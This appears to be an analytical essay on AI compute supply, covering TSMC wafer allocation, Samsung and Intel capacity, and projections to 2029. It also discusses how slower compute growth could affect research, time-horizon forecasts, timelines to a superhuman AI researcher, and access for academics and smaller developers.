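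Cloud companies told TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, in early 2026 that TSMC's chips were their bottleneck and that they had planned their power supply years before, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. In October, TSMC's management said AI demand was still far above what the company could supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026). Yet Wei said TSMC was planning prudently for 2027 because expensive components and an uncertain economy were hurting sales of consumer products. If phone makers order less, AI companies can have more of TSMC's existing wafer capacity, but TSMC has less reason to build extra fabs.

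The shortage may be smaller than Wei's remarks suggest. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* puts demand for the most advanced wafers at 110 to 120 percent of capacity, which it calls a ballpark estimate. Chip designers may also be holding back orders for processors because they cannot get the memory to go with them.

### Who gets TSMC's wafers

TSMC plans capacity years ahead with its customers and the cloud companies that buy from them, rather than selling wafers to the highest bidder. It checks these companies' forecasts against its own view of the market. Wei says it takes more than five years to develop a process and a product, prepare the capacity and reach high volume. A customer that orders late therefore cannot get many wafers quickly, even if it offers to pay more.

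In 2026 TSMC was giving AI companies clear priority over makers of consumer electronics, according to Chiam and colleagues. AI chips are larger and need more complex packaging, so each one brings TSMC more revenue. AI developers have also signed multi-year contracts for compute, which makes future orders easier to predict. Phone sales were hardly growing even before memory became expensive.

This way of planning probably helped Nvidia more than anyone. Epoch AI estimated in January that Nvidia supplied about 60 percent of the computing power sold in the third quarter of 2025. Nvidia sells to nearly every large cloud company, so it can commit to large volumes early without depending on one customer's plans. It can also afford to order too many wafers. Epoch AI puts the price of a GB300 chip at about $43,000, and Nvidia's margins are high, so it loses far more in sales when it is a wafer short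 than it spends on a spare one. Google, by contrast, asked for more wafers late and could get only a few.

The customers that get priority can change with each new process. TSMC designed A16 for AI and other high-performance chips, and SemiAnalysis expects phone makers to skip it and Nvidia to benefit most. TSMC is designing the A14 process for phones as well, and SemiAnalysis forecasts that Apple will take 67 percent of A14 capacity. AI's share of the newest process could then fall even as its share of all advanced wafers keeps rising.

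### Could Samsung and Intel make up the difference?

TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's advanced wafers, according to Epoch AI. Its competitors together make about 11 wafers for every 100 of TSMC's. If demand exceeds TSMC's capacity by 10 to 20 percent, Samsung and Intel would have to double or almost triple that combined output to meet it.

Smaller increases in advanced wafer output would still help AI, because AI uses only a minority of those wafers. If TSMC's competitors doubled their output and AI got all the extra wafers, AI's wafer supply would rise by about 40 percent. This would be a one-time increase spread over several years, and the new fabs would need EUV machines that TSMC and the memory makers also want.

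So far there is more evidence about customers than about production volumes. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has won orders for two generations of Tesla's AI chips, which TSMC will also make, and that it has entered Nvidia's data centre supply chain. Samsung can use its profits from memory chips to pay for expansion. Intel has the support of the American government, which gives chip designers a political reason to order from it. These advantages don't ensure that either company's factories will produce enough working chips.

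Wei wants to leave his competitors as little business as possible. He said in October that TSMC had sent a team to evaluate sites in Texas and was discussing Terafab with Elon Musk. 聯合新聞網 reports that TSMC insists on running any such fab itself.

### A projection to 2029

Suppose the stock of AI compute is 100 at the end of 2026, and 65 of that was added during the year. That amount is between those implied by the two recent growth rates, which are 62 if the stock grew 2.6-fold and 67 if it tripled.

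If AI's share of wafers stopped rising, Dwarkesh Patel's other two factors would make additions grow 1.4 × 1.2 ≈ 1.7-fold a year. The world would add 65 × 1.7 ≈ 111 in 2027, and the stock would reach 211. The table compares this with additions that keep growing 2.5-fold, and with a gradual slowdown from one rate to the other:

| Yearly growth in additions | Stock, end of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | Yearly growth in the stock |
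|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 211 | 398 | 718 | 2.1, 1.9, 1.8 |
| 2.5-fold, then 2.0, then 1.7 | 263 | 588 | 1,140 | 2.6, 2.2, 1.9 |
| 2.5-fold | 263 | 669 | 1,684 | 2.6, 2.5, 2.5 |

Even in the slowest case, the stock of compute grows sevenfold in three years. Because additions grow at different rates in each case, the fastest case has more than twice as much compute as the slowest by 2029.

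For annual additions to AI compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, AI's share of advanced wafers would have to rise from about a quarter in 2026 to roughly 80 percent in 2029. If new fabs and faster machines raised wafer output by 30 percent a year instead of 20, the share would have to reach about 65 percent. Neither share is impossible, but both would require AI companies to take most of the world's advanced wafers.

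Buyers would also have to pay for the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the performance each dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023. If that continues, increasing the amount of compute added each year 2.5-fold annually would require spending to rise almost 70 percent a year, about as fast as the large cloud companies have been raising theirs. Spending of $1 trillion in 2026 would then reach $4.7 trillion in 2029. For 1.7-fold annual growth, spending would have to rise only 14 percent a year, reaching $1.5 trillion in 2029. Both totals would be higher if scarcity let chip and memory makers raise their prices.

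The gradual slowdown therefore looks most likely. AI chipmakers can still take wafers from other products in 2027, but by 2029 they will have taken many of the easier ones, and growth will depend more on new fabs and better chips. The slowdown could come earlier if memory stays scarce or funding runs out. It could also be sharper than the table shows. If compute per wafer improved only 1.26-fold a year, as it has since the H100, additions would eventually grow just 1.5-fold a year.

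The memory capacity of the world's AI chips may grow more slowly than their arithmetic capacity. A Rubin processor has about as much fast memory as a GB300 but does roughly twice the arithmetic. For agents with long conversations, the useful supply of compute could therefore grow less than the table shows. Retirements matter less, since scrapping every chip sold before 2026 would shrink the stock at the end of 2029 by only 5 percent in the slowest case.

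### How long can the leading developers outgrow the total?

Epoch AI's central estimates for the five largest developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Not all of the 20 million sold by then were running, because new chips take time to install. If installation took one quarter, about 16 million were running, and the five developers had 38 percent of them. If it took two quarters, 12 million were running, and the five had about half.

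OpenAI and Anthropic alone had 18 percent of the 16 million. If their compute quadruples in 2026, as forecast, they will have about a quarter of the world's stock at the end of the year. With continued fourfold growth, the two would need this much of it:

| Yearly growth in world additions | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 49% | 103% | – |
| 2.5-fold | 39% | 61% | 98% |

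Faster chip production would therefore give the two companies only about one more year of fourfold growth. In practice they would have to slow down earlier, because other companies will not give up all their chips.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute could still grow quickly. If together they held 60 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2029, their compute would grow about 2.6-fold a year with the slowest growth in additions and 3.4-fold with the fastest. In both cases, they would have to obtain nearly two thirds of all the compute added over those three years. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth, so OpenAI and Anthropic could reach 60 percent only if companies like these rented out much more of their compute or bought a smaller share of new chips.

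## What would slower growth in compute do to AI progress?

OpenAI and Anthropic's compute cannot grow faster than the world's supply indefinitely, so its growth will eventually slow to about the rate of the total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes three uses of compute where a shortage could slow AI progress: running experiments, running the AI agents that help researchers, and training models. The first two lead to better algorithms, which training turns into more capable models. Slower compute growth could also limit revenue from customers, which helps pay for the next year's chips.

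A developer can cut experiments or the use of agents within days, but the damage appears only in later models. Final training runs would probably shrink last, since they use so little of the research compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in their total compute slowed, by giving training a larger share.

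Any loss of revenue from slower growth in compute would take years to affect research, because developers book most of their compute so far ahead. The loss might also be small. Suppose a developer planned to triple its serving compute but could only double it. It would still earn what it had planned if each chip-hour brought in 50 percent more than expected, which is possible when customers are competing for scarce capacity. A fall in demand would reduce revenue much more.

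### Can research labour replace chips?

How much a compute shortage slows research depends on whether more labour, human or AI, can make up for missing chips. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute used for experiments, L is labour, and F is the research effort they produce. γ is the weight of compute, and the elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Kwa (2026) compares inputs with a low elasticity to left and right shoes, and inputs with a high elasticity to butter and margarine. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

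If compute and labour have equal weight and both start at 1, the elasticity makes this much difference:

| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Most that extra labour can achieve | Labour needed to make up for half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | no ceiling | 1.6 times as much |
| 1 | 3.2 | no ceiling | twice as much |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | no amount is enough |

At the high elasticity, a developer that lost half its experimental compute could keep the same pace with 60 percent more labour. At the low elasticity, even a million AI researchers would not quite restore the old pace, because they would have too few chips to test their ideas.

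AI labour also needs chips, because the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on its inference compute and how efficiently its models use it. A chip shortage could therefore reduce both compute and AI labour, unless the models become more efficient.

### Opposite answers from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity. They define an intelligence explosion as explosive growth in the quality of algorithms, driven by AI systems that do AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the rental price of compute and the amount of compute used to train models.

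The estimate relies on how companies respond to prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy much more compute per employee. Compute became far cheaper over the decade, and compute per employee rose steeply. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that compute and labour are good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu also tried replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. A tenfold larger model requires tenfold larger experiments, so each experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. The price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies did not switch from experiments to people as they would if the two were substitutes. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model,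 but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

How much slower growth in compute would slow AI progress depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts full-size results, the growth of the largest models matters less. But if some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, researchers need more compute every year to run the same number of useful tests.

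The data cannot settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experimental compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments is the same for every company and year, so the input that the alternative version is supposed to study never varies. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the one-third estimate could be badly wrong. Denain and Wu's later figures also suggest that experiments and other development work used far more of OpenAI's compute in 2024 than final training runs did. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same factor every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

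The elasticity matters for an intelligence explosion because it determines how much a growing number of AI researchers can achieve with a fixed number of chips. If compute and labour are complements, the fixed number of chips limits total research effort. An explosion would then require each advance to make the next so much easier that even a constant human workforce could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If the inputs are substitutes, an explosion requires only that the growing AI workforce outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Later theory has not resolved the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models how AI labour replaces human labour but leaves shortages of experimental and training compute to future work.

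Kwa uses a compromise suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is roughly labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With labour held constant, tripling compute in a year would speed up research about 1.6-fold, while increasing it only 1.7-fold would speed up research about 1.3-fold. To make up the difference, labour's annual growth factor would have to be about 1.6 times what it otherwise would be. Hiring could hardly sustain that for long, but AI labour might.

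### Forecasts of how long a task AI can do

METR measures AI progress by the length of software tasks that agents can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks that agents could complete with a 50% success rate doubled every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how this trend would change if compute grew more slowly.

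In their model, task length depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. Slower growth in compute therefore slows both sources of progress. If the growth rate of research compute halves, the growth rate of task length halves too. A fall from threefold to 1.7-fold growth a year is a halving in this sense, because compute that grows 1.7-fold a year takes two years to grow about threefold. The doubling time of task length would then rise from seven months to 14.

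The paper tests one part of its model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the language models share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, task length rose with compute in nearly a straight line, as the paper's model predicts. The paper estimates that, with no change in algorithms, ten times the training compute lets an agent do tasks almost three times as long.

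The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections from September 2025, under which its compute grows at close to the old rate until about 2028 and then much more slowly. Agents would then complete half of all one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and would reach 80 percent seven years later than without the slowdown.

Slower growth would delay harder milestones more, because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would arrive one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 would arrive four years late. The delays would be longer still if extra compute brings diminishing returns, and the two model families provide weak evidence that it does. With diminishing returns, AI would reach 50 percent success on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

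A company's spending plan is an unreliable basis for forecasts beyond 2028. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, for instance, grew almost fivefold in the first half of 2026. More importantly, the model leaves out AI labour. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers as a check, the result changed little, and halving compute growth still cut growth in task length by about 45 percent. But they say the model holds only while compute, not labour, limits research.

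Later evidence counts against that assumption. *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer doubling time at 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year. In their model, growth in task length can double only if growth in compute doubles, and nothing suggests that it did. A change of method explains part of the difference. Epoch AI found that capabilities rose two to three times faster among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, than among earlier models. Three of its four measures showed the acceleration. Reasoning models use more inference compute and more reinforcement learning, so developers had found new ways to turn compute into ability.

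### Do larger projects take too long?

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued for Epoch AI in 2025 that compute would slow down even if nothing ran out. Their reason was lead time, the delay between planning a new model and releasing it, which increases with the size of the investment:

| Investment in compute | Slowest step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
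| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new fab | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year to lead times. Investors are unlikely to increase spending a thousandfold at once, because an error would be ruinous. They prefer to increase it tenfold and see what the resulting models earn before deciding again, so longer lead times delay each decision. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expected one around 2035.

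The five-year delay depends heavily on investors waiting to see the results of one round before they commit to the next. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, so the lead time itself would increase by less than two years. The rest accumulates from one round to the next. Much of the delay disappears if investors don't wait.

In 2026 they often did. Lenders financed Anthropic's $50 billion plan when the company was still far smaller, and OpenAI's spending grew about threefold a year, faster than the essay's 2.2-fold rate. Edelman and Ho had allowed for shorter lead times, noting that Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Their argument about fabs has held up much better, because money has not made fabs much quicker to build.

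Epoch AI was more optimistic in another report, *AI in 2030*, where it judged that compute could keep growing until the end of the decade. That is compatible with the argument about lead times, since growth can be physically possible but slower than the trend implies. In its 2024 study of the limits to 2030, Epoch AI also considered continued growth feasible and expected electric power to be the tightest constraint. That study is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since found more ways to generate power, while memory and cleanrooms have become scarcer.

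### Why did some forecasts become shorter?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts in the opposite direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather keep it and dismiss its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

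Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on an 11-week investigation. Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues derive a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In the passages quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also saw no sign that training or experimental compute would become a significant bottleneck within 12 months.

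Lifland and colleagues reached their date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose good ideas and experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks it has automated gives late 2027, and staff reports of their own productivity give mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

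These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's view of those bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information, and it said it was not confident in its current assessment. *Quickly, There's No Time* takes the acceleration seriously but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

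The staff reports bear directly on whether labour can replace compute. Users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In Greenblatt's formula, 12 times the labour would speed up research almost fourfold, more than twice the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Exaggeration probably explains much of the difference. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. But the compute bottleneck may also explain some of the difference, because researchers who write code much faster still have to wait for chips to test it.

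The short forecasts do not require compute to grow as fast as it did in 2023. The stock of compute still grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and much of the compute developers will use in 2027 was already on order. The long delays that Whitfill and colleagues calculate come from a slowdown after 2028, so a superhuman AI researcher developed in 2027 would arrive before the slowdown had much effect.

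*METR Time Horizons* describes how someone can give a high probability to AI matching people at most work in 2027 or 2028, and still expect a long wait if those years pass without it. AI progress has come largely from companies buying more chips, and they cannot keep that up for many years after 2030, when further growth would cost trillions of dollars. If they don't reach that level of AI during the rapid build-up, growth in compute will slow and progress will slow with it.

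The two groups disagree more about what would happen next. If automated AI researchers can substitute for experimental compute, progress could speed up further even as growth in chip supply slows. If they cannot, a superhuman AI researcher would soon run short of chips for its experiments, and the supply of lithography machines would matter more than before. METR's findings are the best evidence so far that labour can drive much of AI progress. However, they come from a period when Anthropic's compute was growing fast, so they are weak evidence of what AI labour could achieve if that growth stopped.

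### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

One objection to the forecasts of delay is that developers would respond to a shortage by using chips more efficiently, which they have plenty of room to do. From the length of tasks that AI can complete, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, so a developer needs 3.5 times less training compute each year for the same result. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent range of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year while growth in training compute fell from threefold to 1.7-fold, the combined gain would still be sixfold a year, down from about tenfold.

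AI can help to find these savings. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose algorithmic discoveries cut a language model's training time by 1 percent. A developer whose compute triples every year gains as much from about three days of growth, so replacing a generation of chips takes many such discoveries. Efficiency also helps research, because a developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips if the model needs half the compute.

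Scarcity may not add much to the incentive to use compute more efficiently, though. A developer with an 80 percent margin on inference already gains a great deal from every chip-hour it saves. And if better algorithms come from experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a compute shortage slows efficiency gains just when developers need them most. Efficiency gains in serving models are more dependable, since engineers can test many of them on a single rack. They would free chips for research unless customers used up the savings by asking for more.

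### Who would lose access?

A shortage affects buyers differently depending on when they signed their contracts. Rents on Nvidia's H200 rose 160 percent between January and late October 2026, so an academic group renting H200s from a fixed grant could buy less than 40 percent as many chip-hours in late October as in January. A company with a contract from 2024 paid the same as before. It could use the chips for research that newcomers could not afford, or sublet them at a profit.

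Academic groups also fall behind because the largest models keep growing. Suppose a group has enough compute for ten experiments, each a hundredth of the size of a leading training run. If leading runs grow fivefold in a year and the group's compute stays the same, it can then run only two experiments of that relative size, compared with five if leading runs had doubled. A general slowdown would therefore help academic groups in this respect, even as higher rents hurt them.

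New developers without revenue have the same problem on a larger scale, because they must pay current prices with investors' money while established rivals can pay from sales. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least 27 times as much on research compute as Z.ai did in the year to mid-2025. Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap to become very hard to close if compute gets much more expensive, because the developer with the best model earns the most from each chip and can outbid the others for more chips.

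Makers of open-weight models have a further disadvantage because anyone can run their models and charge for the output, so part of the revenue goes to cloud companies that paid nothing for the training. Expensive chips can make a small, efficient open model more attractive to customers without giving its developer the money to train the next one. A large company that earns its money from other businesses, such as Meta or Alibaba, can go without this revenue much longer than a start-up can.

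Users whose tasks are worth little per chip-hour would have their use limited first. Free chatbots, automatic summaries and entertainment are easier to limit than coding tools that companies pay thousands of dollars a month for. Today's versions of these low-value services may stay affordable as the compute needed per task falls, but new versions that need long videos or hours of agent work would have to compete with business uses for chips.

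Old contracts protect developers from rising rents only until they expire, and leave them paying above the market rate if rents fall. A developer that signed a five-year contract at the high prices of October 2026 was already paying more than some newcomers by the end of November. Companies that own their chips, such as Google, face no renewal risk, but they forgo rent at the current price on every chip they keep for research.
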